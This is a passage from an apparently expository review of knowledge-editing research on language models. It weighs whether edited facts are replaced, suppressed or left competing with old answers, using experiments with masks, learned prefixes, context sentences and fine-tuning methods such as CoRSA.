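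In one test, researchers made 100 ROME edits in GPT-2 XL and tried to reverse 50 of them. For those 50, the share of next tokens that matched the unedited model's rose from 21% to 96%. For the other 50, the model still gave the same next token as the edited model in 74% of cases. The method was less selective with MEMIT edits in Llama 3 8B, where the matching rates were 59% with the unedited model for the edits it targeted and 55% with the edited model for the rest.

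Edits therefore leave partly separate traces, which is compatible with the finding that one mask reverses most of them. A ROME edit multiplies a column that depends on the new answer by a row that depends on the subject. Two edits can differ in both the column and the row and still rely on some of the same weights to affect the output. Jiang and colleagues also tried editing the 50 facts back, and in GPT-2 XL this scored 85% on both measures. A method that writes in new answers can do about as well as one that tries to uncover the old ones. This is another reason not to infer from a reversal alone that the edit had left the old fact in place.

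### Where the recovered answer comes from

A ROME edit in GPT-2 XL leaves 47 of the 48 layers unchanged, along with anything they hold about the old fact. *Retention analysis of edited knowledge after fine-tuning* (2025) suggests that edited facts are concentrated in the changed layer, while facts from the original training are spread over many. If so, a one-layer edit almost certainly does not erase the old fact from the whole model. It is not yet known whether the edited matrix still holds any of the old fact.

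Besides training masks, Holmov and colleagues removed weights by simple rules, such as taking out the columns with the largest weights first. Removing whole columns put the old answer ahead in 90% of cases only after they had removed nearly the entire edited matrix. If this also holds when the removed weights are set to zero rather than to their earlier values, the model can prefer the old answer with almost nothing left of the matrix that ROME edited, and the old answer would have to come from outside that matrix.

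The comparison also raises doubts about what the trained mask does. Setting the largest weights in the edited matrix to zero reversed far more edits than restoring their original values. If reversal only required removing the edit, restoring the original values should work at least as well. The trained mask also mostly excludes the weights that the edit changed most. In GPT-2 XL, the average change ROME made at the masked positions was only a tenth of the average across the whole matrix. Holmov and colleagues infer that the mask targets pathways that all edits need. It may also work partly by altering original weights in a way that weakens the edit's signal. Restoring the original values at exactly the masked positions would help to distinguish these explanations.

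Another concern is that the mask might simply favor true answers, because the researchers trained it to make old answers more probable, and in CounterFact the old answers are true and the new ones are false. Testing on held-out facts and relations doesn't rule this out, because their old answers are also true. But a mask that favored true answers should also help unedited models, and *The Truth Beneath the Tokens* found that it mostly lowered their recall. In unedited GPT-2 XL, the share of facts recalled correctly fell from 21.7% to between 4.4% and 14.3%, depending on which editing method the mask came from. In GPT-J it fell from 33.0% to between 26.5% and 28.9%, and in Llama 3 8B it stayed within four points of the original 52.8%.

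This control is evidence against the idea that the mask improves factual recall in general. It also shows that, at least in GPT-2 XL, the mask removes weights the model needs to recall unedited facts. According to the study, recovering an old answer does not establish that the old fact is intact in any particular part of the model.

The reversal success rate is also easier to raise than it may appear. Before editing, GPT-2 XL prefers the true answer to the invented one in about 78% of CounterFact cases. Wang and colleagues found corresponding rates of 79% for GPT-J and 91% for Llama 3 8B. A mask that only cancelled the edits would therefore put the old answer ahead in roughly 78% of cases in GPT-2 XL, close to the 82% that Holmov and colleagues report. In many of these cases, the model can rank the true answer higher without having learned the fact. Unedited GPT-2 XL gave the old answers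 an average probability of only 4.5%, so on many prompts its output would probably have been different. Reporting the rate separately for facts that the model answered correctly before the edit would show how often the mask recovers knowledge.

Edits that correct a model's mistakes would test the whole view better, because they replace a false answer with a true one. If a mask trained on invented changes brought the mistakes back, the reason could not be that the old answers were true. Researchers could run the same test on real changes, for instance by editing a model to name Ternus as Apple's chief executive and checking whether the mask makes it name Cook again.

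## The view that old and new answers are both stored and compete

The experiments on suppression all begin with an edit, which researchers can then remove. But an unedited model can also give an old answer. Its training text covers many years, so if a fact changed during that time, some of the text gives the old answer and some gives the new one. According to the competition view, which starts from such cases, the model learns both answers from this text, and an update only shifts the balance between them.

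An idealized calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose the training text contains the words "The chief executive of Apple is" many times, followed by Cook in n(old) cases and by Ternus in n(new) cases. Training adjusts the model to minimize the total loss

L = −n(old) ln P(old) − n(new) ln P(new)

If these are the only two continuations, their probabilities add up to 1, and the loss is lowest when each probability equals that answer's share of the sentences. The margin is then

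ln P(new) − ln P(old) = ln (n(new) / n(old))

With 900 sentences that name Cook and 100 that name Ternus, the margin is ln(1/9), or about −2.2. Another 800 sentences naming Ternus would bring the margin to zero, and the model would then give each name a probability of 0.5. The new sentences reduce Cook's share but don't remove him.

The same calculation explains why including a date in the question can change the answer. Suppose that of the sentences mentioning late 2026, 95 name Ternus and 5 name Cook. The margin for a question with that date is ln 19, or about +2.9. The model would name Cook when asked without a date and Ternus when given this one, with no change to its weights. Real models also generalize across different wordings and are affected by the order of their training text, so their probabilities won't match the counts exactly.

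### Counting cases where the model has the new answer but prefers the old one

Hossain and colleagues call this situation *parametric temporal conflict*, "parametric" because both answers come from the model's parameters, or weights. To look for it, they used Wikidata records of 8,746 changes of office between 2010 and 2024, covering heads of state, heads of government, chief executives, chairpersons and head coaches. They included a change only if the earlier holder had served at least 180 days and the handover was nearly immediate.

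Their score for an answer, s, is the average log-probability of its tokens. A case counts as a conflict if the old name scores higher on the plain question q and the new name scores higher once the question includes a date from the new holder's term:

s(old | q) > s(new | q)

s(new | q with date) > s(old | q with date)

The formal definition requires the new name to score far higher than the old one on the dated question, but the count includes cases with any lead. The *raw* conflict rate is the share of all 8,746 cases that meet both conditions. The *filtered* rate uses only cases where the new name scores at least −3 on the dated question, an average probability of about 5% per token. The filter is meant to exclude facts the model never learned.

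| Model | Old name ahead on the plain question | Date switches old to new (raw conflict rate) | Date switches new to old | Cases that pass the filter | Filtered conflict rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 53.0% | 2.4% | 1.9% | 28.2% | 4.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 54.4% | 3.6% | 1.6% | 39.8% | 7.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 54.0% | 6.0% | 2.3% | 64.6% | 8.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54.0% | 7.3% | 2.8% | 66.1% | 10.3% |

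The rates of switching from new to old can be calculated from the totals that Hossain and colleagues report. These rates matter because adding a date rewords the question, and any rewording will switch some close cases in each direction. In the smallest model, the date switched almost as many cases to the old name as to the new one. In Llama 3.1, it switched more than twice as many to the new name as to the old one, which is much better evidence that the date helps the model find a newer fact.

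Even so, adding the date to the question changed few preferences. Llama 3.1 preferred the old name in 54.0% of cases, and the date reversed about one in seven of these. In the rest, the model may never have learned the new name, or it may have learned both and still favored the old one when given the date. Counting only reversals leaves out cases of the second kind, so it could miss some of the strongest conflicts.

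The filter is also a weak test of knowledge. Suppose the model gives a name's three tokens probabilities of 0.001, 0.9 and 0.9. The average log-probability is about −2.4, so the name passes, although the model would produce it less than once in a thousand attempts. Long names benefit most because their later tokens are often easy to predict from the earlier ones. When Hossain and colleagues moved the threshold from −4 to −2, the filtered rate rose from 8.7% to 13.9% for Llama 3.1 and from 3.1% to 6.9% for the smallest model, though the order of the four models stayed almost the same.

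A more serious problem is that the "new" officeholder may also have left office. The test includes France's change from Nicolas Sarkozy to François Hollande in 2012. Emmanuel Macron replaced Hollande in 2017, well before these models' training data ended, yet the plain question is in the present tense. When a model prefers Sarkozy to Hollande, both answers are out of date. The conflict rates therefore can't show how often a model names the previous officeholder when asked for the current one, and Hossain and colleagues warn against reading them as estimates of everyday prevalence.

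### How firmly the models hold these preferences

Conflict cases are by definition those in which the dated question reverses the model's preference, so the researchers also tried other changes. Adding "In" and the year before the plain question put the new name ahead in 61% to 81% of these cases, while an instruction to give the most up-to-date fact did so in only 15% to 42%. One would expect this difference if the model had linked each name to a period but not to the idea of being current. The year may also work better because it makes the question more like the dated one that the researchers used to select the cases.

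They then ran the dated question, saved the vector at the last token of the prompt, and put it into the same position in a run with the plain question. At the best layer for each model, this reversed the preference in 72% to 85% of cases. The effect was close to zero in roughly the first 60% of the layers and grew quickly after that.

Hossain and colleagues take this as evidence of where the model represents its preference, but the late layers make the result hard to interpret. In Llama 3.1, the best layer was the last one. The model uses the vector there almost directly to predict the next token, so copying it mostly copies an answer the model had already worked out from the dated question. The result shows when the answer is ready but gives little evidence of where either fact is stored.

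In the other, more informative experiment, the researchers averaged the change that a date makes to this vector, then added a multiple of that average to the vector for plain questions. This addition steered the models toward the new name in 29% to 62% of conflict cases, compared with 18% to 31% for a random change of the same size. The direction of the change clearly mattered in Qwen2.5 7B (62% against 18%) but made much less difference in Mistral (29% against 24%).

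Random changes reversed up to a third of these preferences, so many of the margins must be close to zero. This fits the competition view, which predicts that small changes can decide between two names of similar strength. But the small margins could also arise because some of the conflicts are near-ties between names the model has barely learned.

The models' free answers don't settle the matter. On held-out conflict cases, the models answered the plain question with the old name 0% to 10% of the time and the new name 0% to 21%. When the question put the year first, they gave the new name in 1% to 15% of replies, and Qwen2.5 7B's rate of old names rose from 10% to 26%. These are base models, which haven't had the further training that makes a chatbot answer questions, and many of their replies gave no name, such as "The head of state of Sri Lanka is the President." Comparing the two names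 can detect a preference that such replies hide, but a model that prefers the old name to the new one won't necessarily say it.

### How often the training text mentions a fact

The idealized calculation predicts that an old answer starts with an advantage because there is more text about it. The evidence for this goes back to *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, in which Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) gave models a false statement about a capital city, such as "The capital of Poland is London," and then asked for the capital. They combined 248 countries with each other's capitals to make 62,992 prompts, and tested GPT-2 and Pythia, a family of models with public training data.

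Because the data was public, Yu and colleagues could count how often each country and city appeared in it. They sorted the prompts into ten groups by frequency. The more often a country appeared, the more often the model gave the memorized capital despite the false statement. Larger models, up to the 2.8 billion weights tested, also gave the memorized capital more often. As model size increased, this change appeared first for the most frequently mentioned countries and then for less common ones.

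Models were less willing to accept a false answer when it was a well-known city such as Beijing than when it was an obscure one such as Palikir, the capital of Micronesia. An answer's strength therefore does not simply grow with the number of times its name appears. The likely reason is that the model already connects Beijing firmly with another country. For Ternus, then, the strength of the new answer depends on how often the training text names him as Apple's chief executive, not on how often it mentions him at all. Years of articles about him as head of hardware could even make the new fact harder to establish.

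More recent results are mixed. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) repeated the test in *Memory vs. Context?* with 31 models and 47,299 prompts about capitals. In 17 of the models, the share of memorized answers rose at least modestly with the country's frequency (a rank correlation of 0.3 or more, and a gap of at least five points between the most and least frequent tenths). The effect was absent in Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B, the largest model they tested.

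Fouilhé and colleagues offer two explanations. Qwen3's developers trained it on 36 trillion tokens, compared with 300 billion for Pythia, so its training data may have included enough text about even the least-mentioned countries for it to learn their capitals thoroughly. Alternatively, the frequencies may be wrong for Qwen3, because its training data isn't public and the researchers used general word frequencies instead. If the first explanation is right, frequency could still matter when a fact has just changed, because a chief executive appointed this year has had only a few months of coverage, compared with decades for every country's capital.

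The wording of the prompt also had a large effect. In Qwen3-14B, beginning the answer with "Of course, the capital of" instead of using a question-and-answer format could change the share of memorized answers by up to 95 percentage points, though the largest phrasing effect reported in the study's abstract is 80 points. Phrasing can therefore easily outweigh frequency, and a frequency effect measured with one wording may not hold for another.

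Both studies also set a memorized fact against a false statement in the prompt, whereas the competition view concerns two facts that the model learned in training. Nobody has yet counted how often each fact appears in the training text and compared the counts with the margin. The nearest evidence comes from Vladika and colleagues, who searched OLMo 2's public training data and found more mentions of older medical reviews than of newer ones, but did not match the counts to individual answers.

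The conflict cases offer some indirect support. In the three larger models that Hossain and colleagues tested, conflicts were most common for changes in 2020 and 2021. One would expect this peak if new holders from earlier years had enough coverage to outweigh the old ones, while the latest had too little for the models to learn them. Conflicts were also most common for heads of state, reaching 23.5% of cases in Llama 3.1. Models have probably learned both the old and the new leader of a country, but may have learned neither coach of a minor football club.

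Hossain and colleagues also counted the conflicts that pairs of models shared. Mistral and Llama 3.1 shared 193, while the two Qwen models shared only 38, although the Qwen models have the same design and training data. But Mistral and Llama 3.1 had more conflicts to share. If the conflicts had fallen on cases at random, the first pair would have shared about 38 and the second about 8, so each pair overlapped about five times as much as chance would predict. The comparison therefore doesn't support the researchers' suggestion that the recency of the training data matters more than family resemblance. It does show that the models tend to have trouble with the same facts, which a common cause such as frequency would produce.

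### Monthly training on changed Wikipedia articles

In a 2023 experiment, Kim and colleagues tried to shift the balance by training a model on newer text. The resulting models were almost evenly split between old and new answers, which makes the experiment relevant to this view. Kim and colleagues started from their February 2023 T5-large model and trained it on each month's changed passages in three ways. In one version, they trained all the weights. In the other two, K-Adapter and LoRA, they added small trainable parts and froze the half of the model that reads the input.

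Each month they also trained a copy of the model on 80,000 questions about unchanged facts to teach it the answer format, then asked it about facts that had changed. For comparison, they tested the February model without any monthly training and a retrieval system that could look up the current passage. The table shows the average of their six monthly results.

| Model | Free answers matching the outdated answer | Free answers matching the updated answer | Outdated answer chosen in the forced choice |
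|---|---|---|---|
| February model, no monthly training | 2.5% | 2.4% | 53.3% |
| All weights trained | 2.4% | 2.3% | 52.1% |
| K-Adapter | 2.6% | 2.7% | 51.6% |
| LoRA | 2.7% | 2.8% | 51.8% |
| Retrieval | 4.3% | 21.7% | not tested |

The researchers conclude that the models failed both to forget the outdated facts and to learn the updated ones. In the forced choice, the trained models picked the outdated answer more than half the time in 17 of 18 monthly tests. The exception was K-Adapter in May, at 49.7%.

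Before the February model had seen any of the updates, its choices between the old and new answers were almost as even as they were after six more months of training. The split therefore existed before the two answers could compete, so it doesn't show that the model stores both with equal strength. The training moved the split by less than two points, and some of that movement could be chance, since each result comes from a single training run.

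The models had learned very little to begin with. About 95% of their free answers matched neither the old answer nor the new one. Monthly training also hardly helped with entirely new facts, which had no old answer to interfere. The February model got 4.8% of the questions about these facts right on average, and the best of the trained versions got 5.1%. The retrieval system's much higher score shows that a model could find many of the answers in the text. The simplest explanation is that this small model learned almost nothing from the monthly passages.

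Kim and colleagues looked for a cause in the *gradients*, which determine how much each training example changes each weight. Passages with an updated fact produced much smaller gradients than passages with a new fact. They suggest that the model treated the updated text as familiar because it resembled the old text, so training changed the weights too little for the model to forget the outdated answer.

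This explanation doesn't fit well when the model strongly favors the old answer. For a single blank, the gradient for each answer's output score is that answer's predicted probability, minus 1 if the answer is correct. If a model gives the old answer a probability of 0.9 and the new answer 0.05, the gradients are 0.9 and −0.95, close to the largest possible. If it already gives the new answer 0.9, they shrink to about a tenth of that size. Training on the new answer should therefore produce a large correction in a model that gives the old one a high probability.

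Small gradients probably reflect the rest of the passage. Each passage had many blanks, and if only one number in an article had changed, the model could fill in most of the other blanks from what it had learned in February. Kim and colleagues compared passages by number of blanks, but they measured the gradient over the whole passage. Measuring it only for the blank with the changed fact would show whether the new answer produced a weak correction. This would be most useful for numbers and dates, because the models scored close to zero on updated facts of these kinds.

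Starting the question with a date, such as "As of May 2023", lowered these models' accuracy, and when asked for a date, they often repeated the one in the question. Hossain and colleagues found the opposite effect in their four models. But T5-large had stored so few of the answers that it had little for a date to help it recall, so this result is weak evidence about models that have learned both answers.

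### Facts that lose their place without disappearing

A model can also stop giving an answer it has learned even though the answer keeps much of the probability it gained in training. O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, found this by teaching Qwen3-4B twenty invented facts, such as that the metal Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. They trained a LoRA adapter on each fact and merged it into the weights before starting on the next.

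One version of the training text repeated a single statement of the fact in two formats. The other used 24 varied examples, including rewordings, questions and consequences. After the twentieth fact, models trained on repeated statements correctly answered only 1% of questions about the first nineteen, compared with 46% for models trained on varied examples.

How well the model retained a fact depended on how the researchers trained the later ones. In a separate test, they taught the model one fact and then ten others, choosing repeated or varied text independently for each stage. The model kept 8% to 9% accuracy on the first fact when the later facts used repeated statements, compared with 44% to 48% when they used varied examples. The way the model had learned the first fact made no clear difference. One possible reason is that training on a single repeated sentence changes the weights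 more. O'Neill and colleagues mention this as a limitation because they did not control the size of the updates.

They then examined the facts that the models could no longer use. For each one, they measured the log-probability of a standard statement of the fact before the model learned it, just afterward, and at the end of the sequence. The remaining share of the gain is

(ln P(end) − ln P(before)) / (ln P(after learning) − ln P(before))

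For the facts trained with repeated statements, the model failed every question at the end in 54 cases. Each fact was counted separately for each of three training runs. A median of 69% of the gain remained in these cases, so the model had not returned to its state before learning the fact, even though the fact would have seemed forgotten in a test based only on the model's answers.

The 69% is a share of the gain in log-probability, so the statement's probability can still have fallen a lot. Suppose the log-probability of a statement was −60 before training, −10 just after, and −25.5 at the end. It has kept 34.5 of the 50 points it gained, or 69%. But the statement is now about five million times less probable than it was just after training (e^15.5 is about 5.4 million). It is also far more probable than before the model learned it. Both facts are compatible with an answer that remains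 in the weights but is no longer the most probable one.

Some of the gain could also arise because twenty rounds of training on short declarative sentences about invented subjects make any such sentence more probable. Tracking similar invented statements that the model never learned would show how much of the 69% is specific to the forgotten facts.

Of the 327 wrong replies in these cases, 225 included material from a fact that the model had learned later. When the model was asked about one invented subject, its reply often described another. This resembles competition, but the facts were about different subjects and were not successive answers to the same question. A closer test would teach a model that one company had three chief executives in turn and measure the probability of all three names after each change.

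The experiment is also evidence against the view that every lost answer has been erased. But it doesn't distinguish competition from suppression, because later training might have added a signal that blocks the earlier fact. O'Neill and colleagues also didn't show that the forgotten answers could be recovered.

### Training that also pushes the old answer down

If the old and new answers compete, an update should work better when it weakens the old answer as well as strengthening the new one. Ordinary fine-tuning on new facts weakens the old answer only indirectly, because its loss, −ln P(new), depends on the probability of the new answer and not on how much of the remaining probability goes to the old one.

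Suppose training raises the probability of Ternus to 0.6. If Cook has the other 0.4, the margin is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4. If Cook has only 0.04 and other names share the remaining 0.36, the margin is ln 15, or about 2.7. The loss is the same in both cases, but in the first a small change would make Cook the more probable answer again. Nguyen and colleagues observed something like the first case when they fine-tuned Qwen3-4B. The new answers became more probable during training, but the old ones stayed more probable than the researchers wanted.

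Their training method, CoRSA, adds a second loss, direct preference optimization (DPO), which developers normally use to teach a model which of two replies people prefer. Here the preferred reply is the new answer and the other is the old one. If m is the margin of the model in training and m₀ is the margin it had before the update, this loss simplifies to

L = −ln σ(β(m − m₀))

where σ is the function 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β is a constant, set to 0.1. Since m₀ is fixed, the model can reduce this loss only by raising the margin. It could do so by making both answers less probable, as long as the old one falls faster, so CoRSA keeps the ordinary loss as well to hold the new answer up.

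Nguyen and colleagues compared CoRSA with ordinary LoRA training, MEMIT, and F-Learning, an earlier method that makes a model forget the old facts and then trains it on the new ones. The table shows their results for Qwen3-4B on reworded questions from CounterFact. The last two columns can be calculated from the first two.

| Method | New answer | Old answer | Neither | Old share of old and new |
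|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 25.29% | 9.81% | 64.90% | 28% |
| MEMIT | 26.95% | 8.58% | 64.47% | 24% |
| F-Learning | 28.71% | 7.07% | 64.22% | 20% |
| CoRSA | 39.71% | 1.28% | 59.01% | 3% |

CoRSA cut the rate of old answers on one test set by almost seven-eighths compared with ordinary LoRA training. On two others, the rate fell from 6.80% to 2.21% and from 3.57% to 0.03%. However, CoRSA takes about twice as long to train.

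The CoRSA results fit less neatly with a contest between two stored answers, because the old answer was only one of many alternatives to the new one. The share of old answers fell by 8.5 percentage points while the share of new answers rose by 14.4, so at least 5.9 points of the gain must have come from replies that had matched neither. Even with CoRSA, the model gave neither the old nor the new answer to most of the reworded questions.

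CoRSA differs from ordinary training in more than the added loss, so the drop in old answers may have several causes. Nguyen and colleagues removed one component at a time and measured how often the model gave the new answer on these questions. Removing the DPO loss lowered the rate from 39.71% to 29.03%. Removing *sharpness-aware minimization*, which favors weights whose neighbors also have a low loss, lowered it to 27.36%. The researchers don't report how often these reduced versions gave the old answer, so their results don't establish that the DPO loss caused the drop from 9.81% to 1.28%.

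### When an update survives later training

Developers keep training a model after they have updated it, and each round changes weights that hold earlier updates. Nguyen and colleagues derived a condition under which the new answer is sure to stay ahead. Let φ be the adapter's weights after the first update, and γ the margin at that point, which is positive if the update has worked. Later training adds a change Δ to the weights. A second-order Taylor expansion of the margin gives

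m(φ + Δ) = γ + g·Δ + ½ ΔᵀHΔ

Here g is the gradient of the margin, which says how the margin responds to a small change in each weight. H is the matrix of its second derivatives, which describe how it curves, at some point between φ and φ + Δ. If the curvature there is never greater than κ in any direction, the last term can't be lower than −½κ‖Δ‖², where ‖Δ‖ is the size of the change. The margin therefore stays positive if

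γ > −g·Δ + ½κ‖Δ‖²

The first term on the right is the loss caused by moving in a harmful direction, and the second is the most that curvature could add to it. A developer can't control g·Δ because nobody knows in advance what the later training will be. But the developer can use the DPO loss and sharpness-aware minimization to aim for a larger margin and lower curvature.

Suppose an update gives Ternus a margin of 1.5 over Cook, which makes him about 4.5 times as probable. Later training on an unrelated subject moves the weights a distance of 0.5, with g·Δ = −0.6 and κ = 4. The right-hand side is 0.6 + ½ × 4 × 0.25 = 1.1. The margin can't fall below 1.5 − 1.1 = 0.4, so Ternus stays ahead. The table shows what happens when one of these conditions changes.

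| Case | Margin after the update | g·Δ | Curvature κ | Size of later change | Lowest possible margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 1.5 | −0.6 | 4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Smaller margin | 0.8 | −0.6 | 4 | 0.5 | −0.3 |
| Lower curvature | 1.5 | −0.6 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.65 |
| Later change twice as large | 1.5 | −1.2 | 4 | 1.0 | −1.7 |

A negative number in the last column means only that "Cook" could end up with the higher score, because the curvature term is a worst-case estimate and the actual margin may be much higher. Doubling the size of the later change doubles the first loss but quadruples the second, which suggests that an update may last through several small rounds of training and then fail in one large round.

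Nguyen and colleagues tested this by training an adapter on CounterFact and then on facts from another test set. With ordinary LoRA training, old answers that had seemed to be gone came back in 17.1% of samples in Qwen3-4B and 11.5% in Llama 3.1 8B. With CoRSA, the rates were 7.7% and 3.7%. In an example from a further test, researchers updated the footballer Gary Cahill's club from Chelsea to Crystal Palace and then trained the model on other players. The LoRA model went back to answering Chelsea, but the model edited with MEMIT answered Arsenal and the F-Learning model answered Nottingham Forest. Later training can therefore remove a new answer without restoring the old one.

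These results are consistent with the condition but don't test it directly. A direct test would require measuring the margin and curvature for individual facts and checking whether the least protected facts were the ones that reverted.

### Whether this is competition or suppression

CoRSA's success shows that lowering the old answer's probability helps. Training can lower that probability in different ways, so the result doesn't show what happens to the old fact inside the model.

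Suppose a model's final scores are 5 for Cook and 3 for Ternus. Ternus's margin over Cook, which equals the difference in their log-probabilities, is −2. After an update, the margin is +2. If the answers compete, training might have lowered Cook's score to 2 and raised Ternus's to 4. If the update suppresses the old fact, the model might still retrieve Cook with a score of 5 and Ternus with 4, while a separate signal subtracts 3 from Cook's score. Both models name Ternus with the same confidence, and they differ only when someone disables the signal. The second model's margin then falls to −1 and it names Cook again, while the first model has no such signal.

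The stability condition can't distinguish the two either, because it depends only on the margin and how the margin responds to changes in the weights. It would also hold for a model that had never stored the old fact and was guessing.

The two views may describe different cases. Hossain and colleagues studied models that had learned both names in their original training, so no edit could have been suppressing the old name. Holmov and colleagues studied edits to a few layers of an already trained model. A model could store two competing answers from its training text and also suppress one of them after a later edit.

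For updates made by fine-tuning, the pattern of reversions could help show whether each old answer competes separately with its replacement or one shared mechanism holds back many old answers. In the first case, later training should first bring back the old answers with the smallest margins after the update. In the second, damage to the shared mechanism should bring back many old answers together, including some with large margins. Nguyen and colleagues could test this with their existing experiment, in which later training restores between 4% and 17% of the old answers. They would need to record each fact's margin after the first update and track which old answers return.

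## Whether the old answer returns after a successful edit

A mask can bring old answers back, but it works by removing weights, and the removal may do more than undo the edit. Researchers have also run tests that don't target the edited weights. They put text in front of the question, put trained vectors in front of it, or trained the edited model further on unrelated material. The three views predict different results:

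| View | Text about the old answer | One prefix learned from other edits | Later training on other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement | The old answer returns only as often as the text would suggest it to a model that never knew the fact | The prefix restores only answers that the model could guess | Lost edits give way to various wrong answers |
| Suppression | Text that disturbs the suppressing signal lets the old answer through | The prefix restores many unrelated facts at once | Old answers return as the signal weakens |
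| Competition | The text tips the balance, mostly where the margin is small | The prefix works if it favors older answers in general | Old answers with the smallest margins return first |

An edit can also replace a fact for one wording but not others, so the old answer's return doesn't by itself refute the view that edits replace the old fact. The most useful comparison is with a model that never learned the old fact.

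### Text that brings up the old answer

Xie and colleagues call an edit *superficial* if the model gives the new answer to the plain question but goes back to the old one when a prefix mentions it. After AlphaEdit edits, Llama 3 8B preferred the new answer on 100% of plain prompts. But it gave the old answer in 72.53% of cases when the prompt began with a Wikipedia summary of the old answer, in 68.18% when the prompt repeated the old answer several times, and in 34.52% when the question contained the whole old fact.

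The test contains only cases in which ROME, MEMIT or MEND had already failed, so these rates don't apply to edits in general. AlphaEdit's failures weren't used to select the cases, yet its rate with the summary was higher than those of the other three methods, which ranged from 35.16% to 54.95%. Protecting other facts evidently doesn't make an edit more robust. In Qwen2.5 7B, however, AlphaEdit and ROME had similar rates (53.57% and 55.95%), so AlphaEdit isn't always the weaker method.

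In *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models*, Park, Choi and colleagues (2025) report rates that don't depend on selected failures. They made 1,000 CounterFact edits and had GPT-4o mini write a sentence of at most 20 words to go before each prompt. For an edit that changed Michael Jordan's sport from basketball to soccer, one sentence said that he started playing basketball in high school, and another mentioned only FIBA, the international basketball federation. An edit counted as successful if the model's next 50 tokens contained the new answer and not the old one.

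The table shows the success rates for Llama 3 8B. The last column is for CoRE, an editing method that Park and colleagues developed to withstand such sentences.

| Sentence before the prompt | Unedited model | After MEMIT | After CoRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.3% | 90.9% | 92.4% |
| Names the subject | 1.1% | 86.4% | 89.0% |
| Names the old answer | 0.4% | 46.4% | 55.4% |
| Names the new answer | 40.1% | 93.6% | 95.1% |
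| Related to the subject | 0.9% | 82.2% | 89.0% |
| Related to the old answer | 0.9% | 72.7% | 83.1% |
| Related to the new answer | 13.0% | 88.0% | 93.2% |

A single sentence that names the old answer cuts MEMIT's success rate almost in half, a drop of 44.5 points. Language models tend to repeat words from their prompts, and this could account for most of the drop even if nothing remained of the old fact. The unedited model never learned invented answers such as Jordan playing soccer, yet when a sentence mentioned the invented answer, the model produced it without the true one in 40.1% of cases, 38.8 points more than without that sentence.

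The FIBA sentence is a better test because it doesn't contain the old answer. Sentences of this kind lowered MEMIT's success rate by 18.2 points. However, a model that has lost the fact about Jordan can still answer "basketball" because it associates FIBA with basketball. In much the same way, sentences related to the new answer raised the unedited model's rate of new answers by 11.7 points.

The strict scoring also counts some correct replies as failures, such as one that says Jordan played soccer and then mentions basketball 30 tokens later. When Park and colleagues looked only at the first 10 tokens, MEMIT's success rate was 86.5% with sentences related to the old answer and 92.4% with random sentences. The gap was wider when the sentence came from the user in a chat format, at 73.9% against 87.4%. The chat comparison is probably the closest to ordinary use, because users do mention related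 things when they ask a question.

### How the added text overrides an edit

Xie and colleagues ran an edited model on the same question with and without a prefix, then copied single vectors from the run with the prefix into the plain run to see what the prefix does inside the model. Copying the vector at the subject's last token lowered the new answer's probability, mainly when the vector came from an early layer. Copying the vector at the end of the prompt had a larger effect in later layers, where the old answer became more probable than the new one.

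They used the logit lens to measure how far the new answer had built up in the subject's vector h after each layer l:

IS(l) = −ln P(new | h(l))

A higher score means the new answer is weaker at that point. In Llama 3, the prefix raised the score in roughly layers 5 to 15. But the old answer ranked below the new one throughout the early layers, so the prefix weakened the new answer there without restoring the old one.

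A mismatch between the edit's key and the altered prompt would explain this. According to Park and colleagues, MEMIT computes its keys with prefixes that begin with common words such as "The" or "Because", which barely affect the fact. A sentence about basketball can shift the key further than these prefixes do. CoRE instead builds its prefixes from the subject, the old answer and the new answer, and penalizes differences between the model's internal vectors across them. This raised the success rate on prompts preceded by a sentence naming the old answer from 46.4% to 55.4%, so a better-fitting edit helps, but many edits still fail.

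The rest of the mechanism is in the later layers, where a few attention heads add support for the old answer at the end of the prompt. When Xie and colleagues set the output of these heads to zero in Llama 3 after ROME edits, the old answer's average probability fell from 57.17% to 35.58%, and the new answer's rose from 16.49% to 20.71%. The old answer was still more likely on average, so these heads explain only part of its return.

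To see what such a head contributes, they split its output matrix into components by singular value decomposition and kept the 5% that most supported the old answer. For one head in layer 27, the five most probable tokens from these components together included the old answer in 64% of cases and the new answer in 5%. A large gap was to be expected, because they had chosen the components for supporting the old answer.

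It is also unclear where the heads get the old answer. The prefix contains it, so the heads could be copying it from the prompt rather than retrieving it from the weights. A prefix about an unrelated third answer would help distinguish the two. If someone edited a product's maker from Microsoft to Apple and put a summary about Nokia before the question, heads that copy should promote Nokia, while heads that retrieve the old fact should still promote Microsoft.

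### A learned prefix as a measuring instrument

*The Truth Beneath the Tokens* describes MEMENTO, a prefix of 16 vectors that the model processes as if they were 16 extra words at the start of the prompt. They are the same kind of vectors that the model converts its input tokens into, but they don't have to match any real words. Because the prefix is the same for every question, it can't supply the old answer to any particular one. In GPT-2 XL it contains 25,600 numbers, far fewer than the roughly 10 million entries in a mask, which leaves less room for memorizing individual answers.

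The researchers edited 1,000 facts and trained the prefix on them while keeping all the model's weights fixed. Training makes the old answers more probable and also minimizes

L = −ln σ(β(ℓ(old) − ℓ(new)) − γ)

where ℓ is an answer's average log-probability per token, β is 2 and γ is 0.5. This is close to the reverse of the DPO loss in CoRSA, which pushes the new answer above the old one. Two further terms keep the model's behavior on unrelated text close to normal and pull its predictions toward those of the unedited model.

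With the prefix, the edited model's top prediction matched the unedited model's for 80.07% of 1,000 held-out edits across three models and five editing methods, with a range of 72% to 86%. A prefix trained on one method's edits worked nearly as well on edits by the other methods (74% to 83%). Even a single vector restored the original top prediction in more than half the cases after MEMIT edits. A version made of ordinary text, which anyone could paste into a prompt, reached 49.0%.

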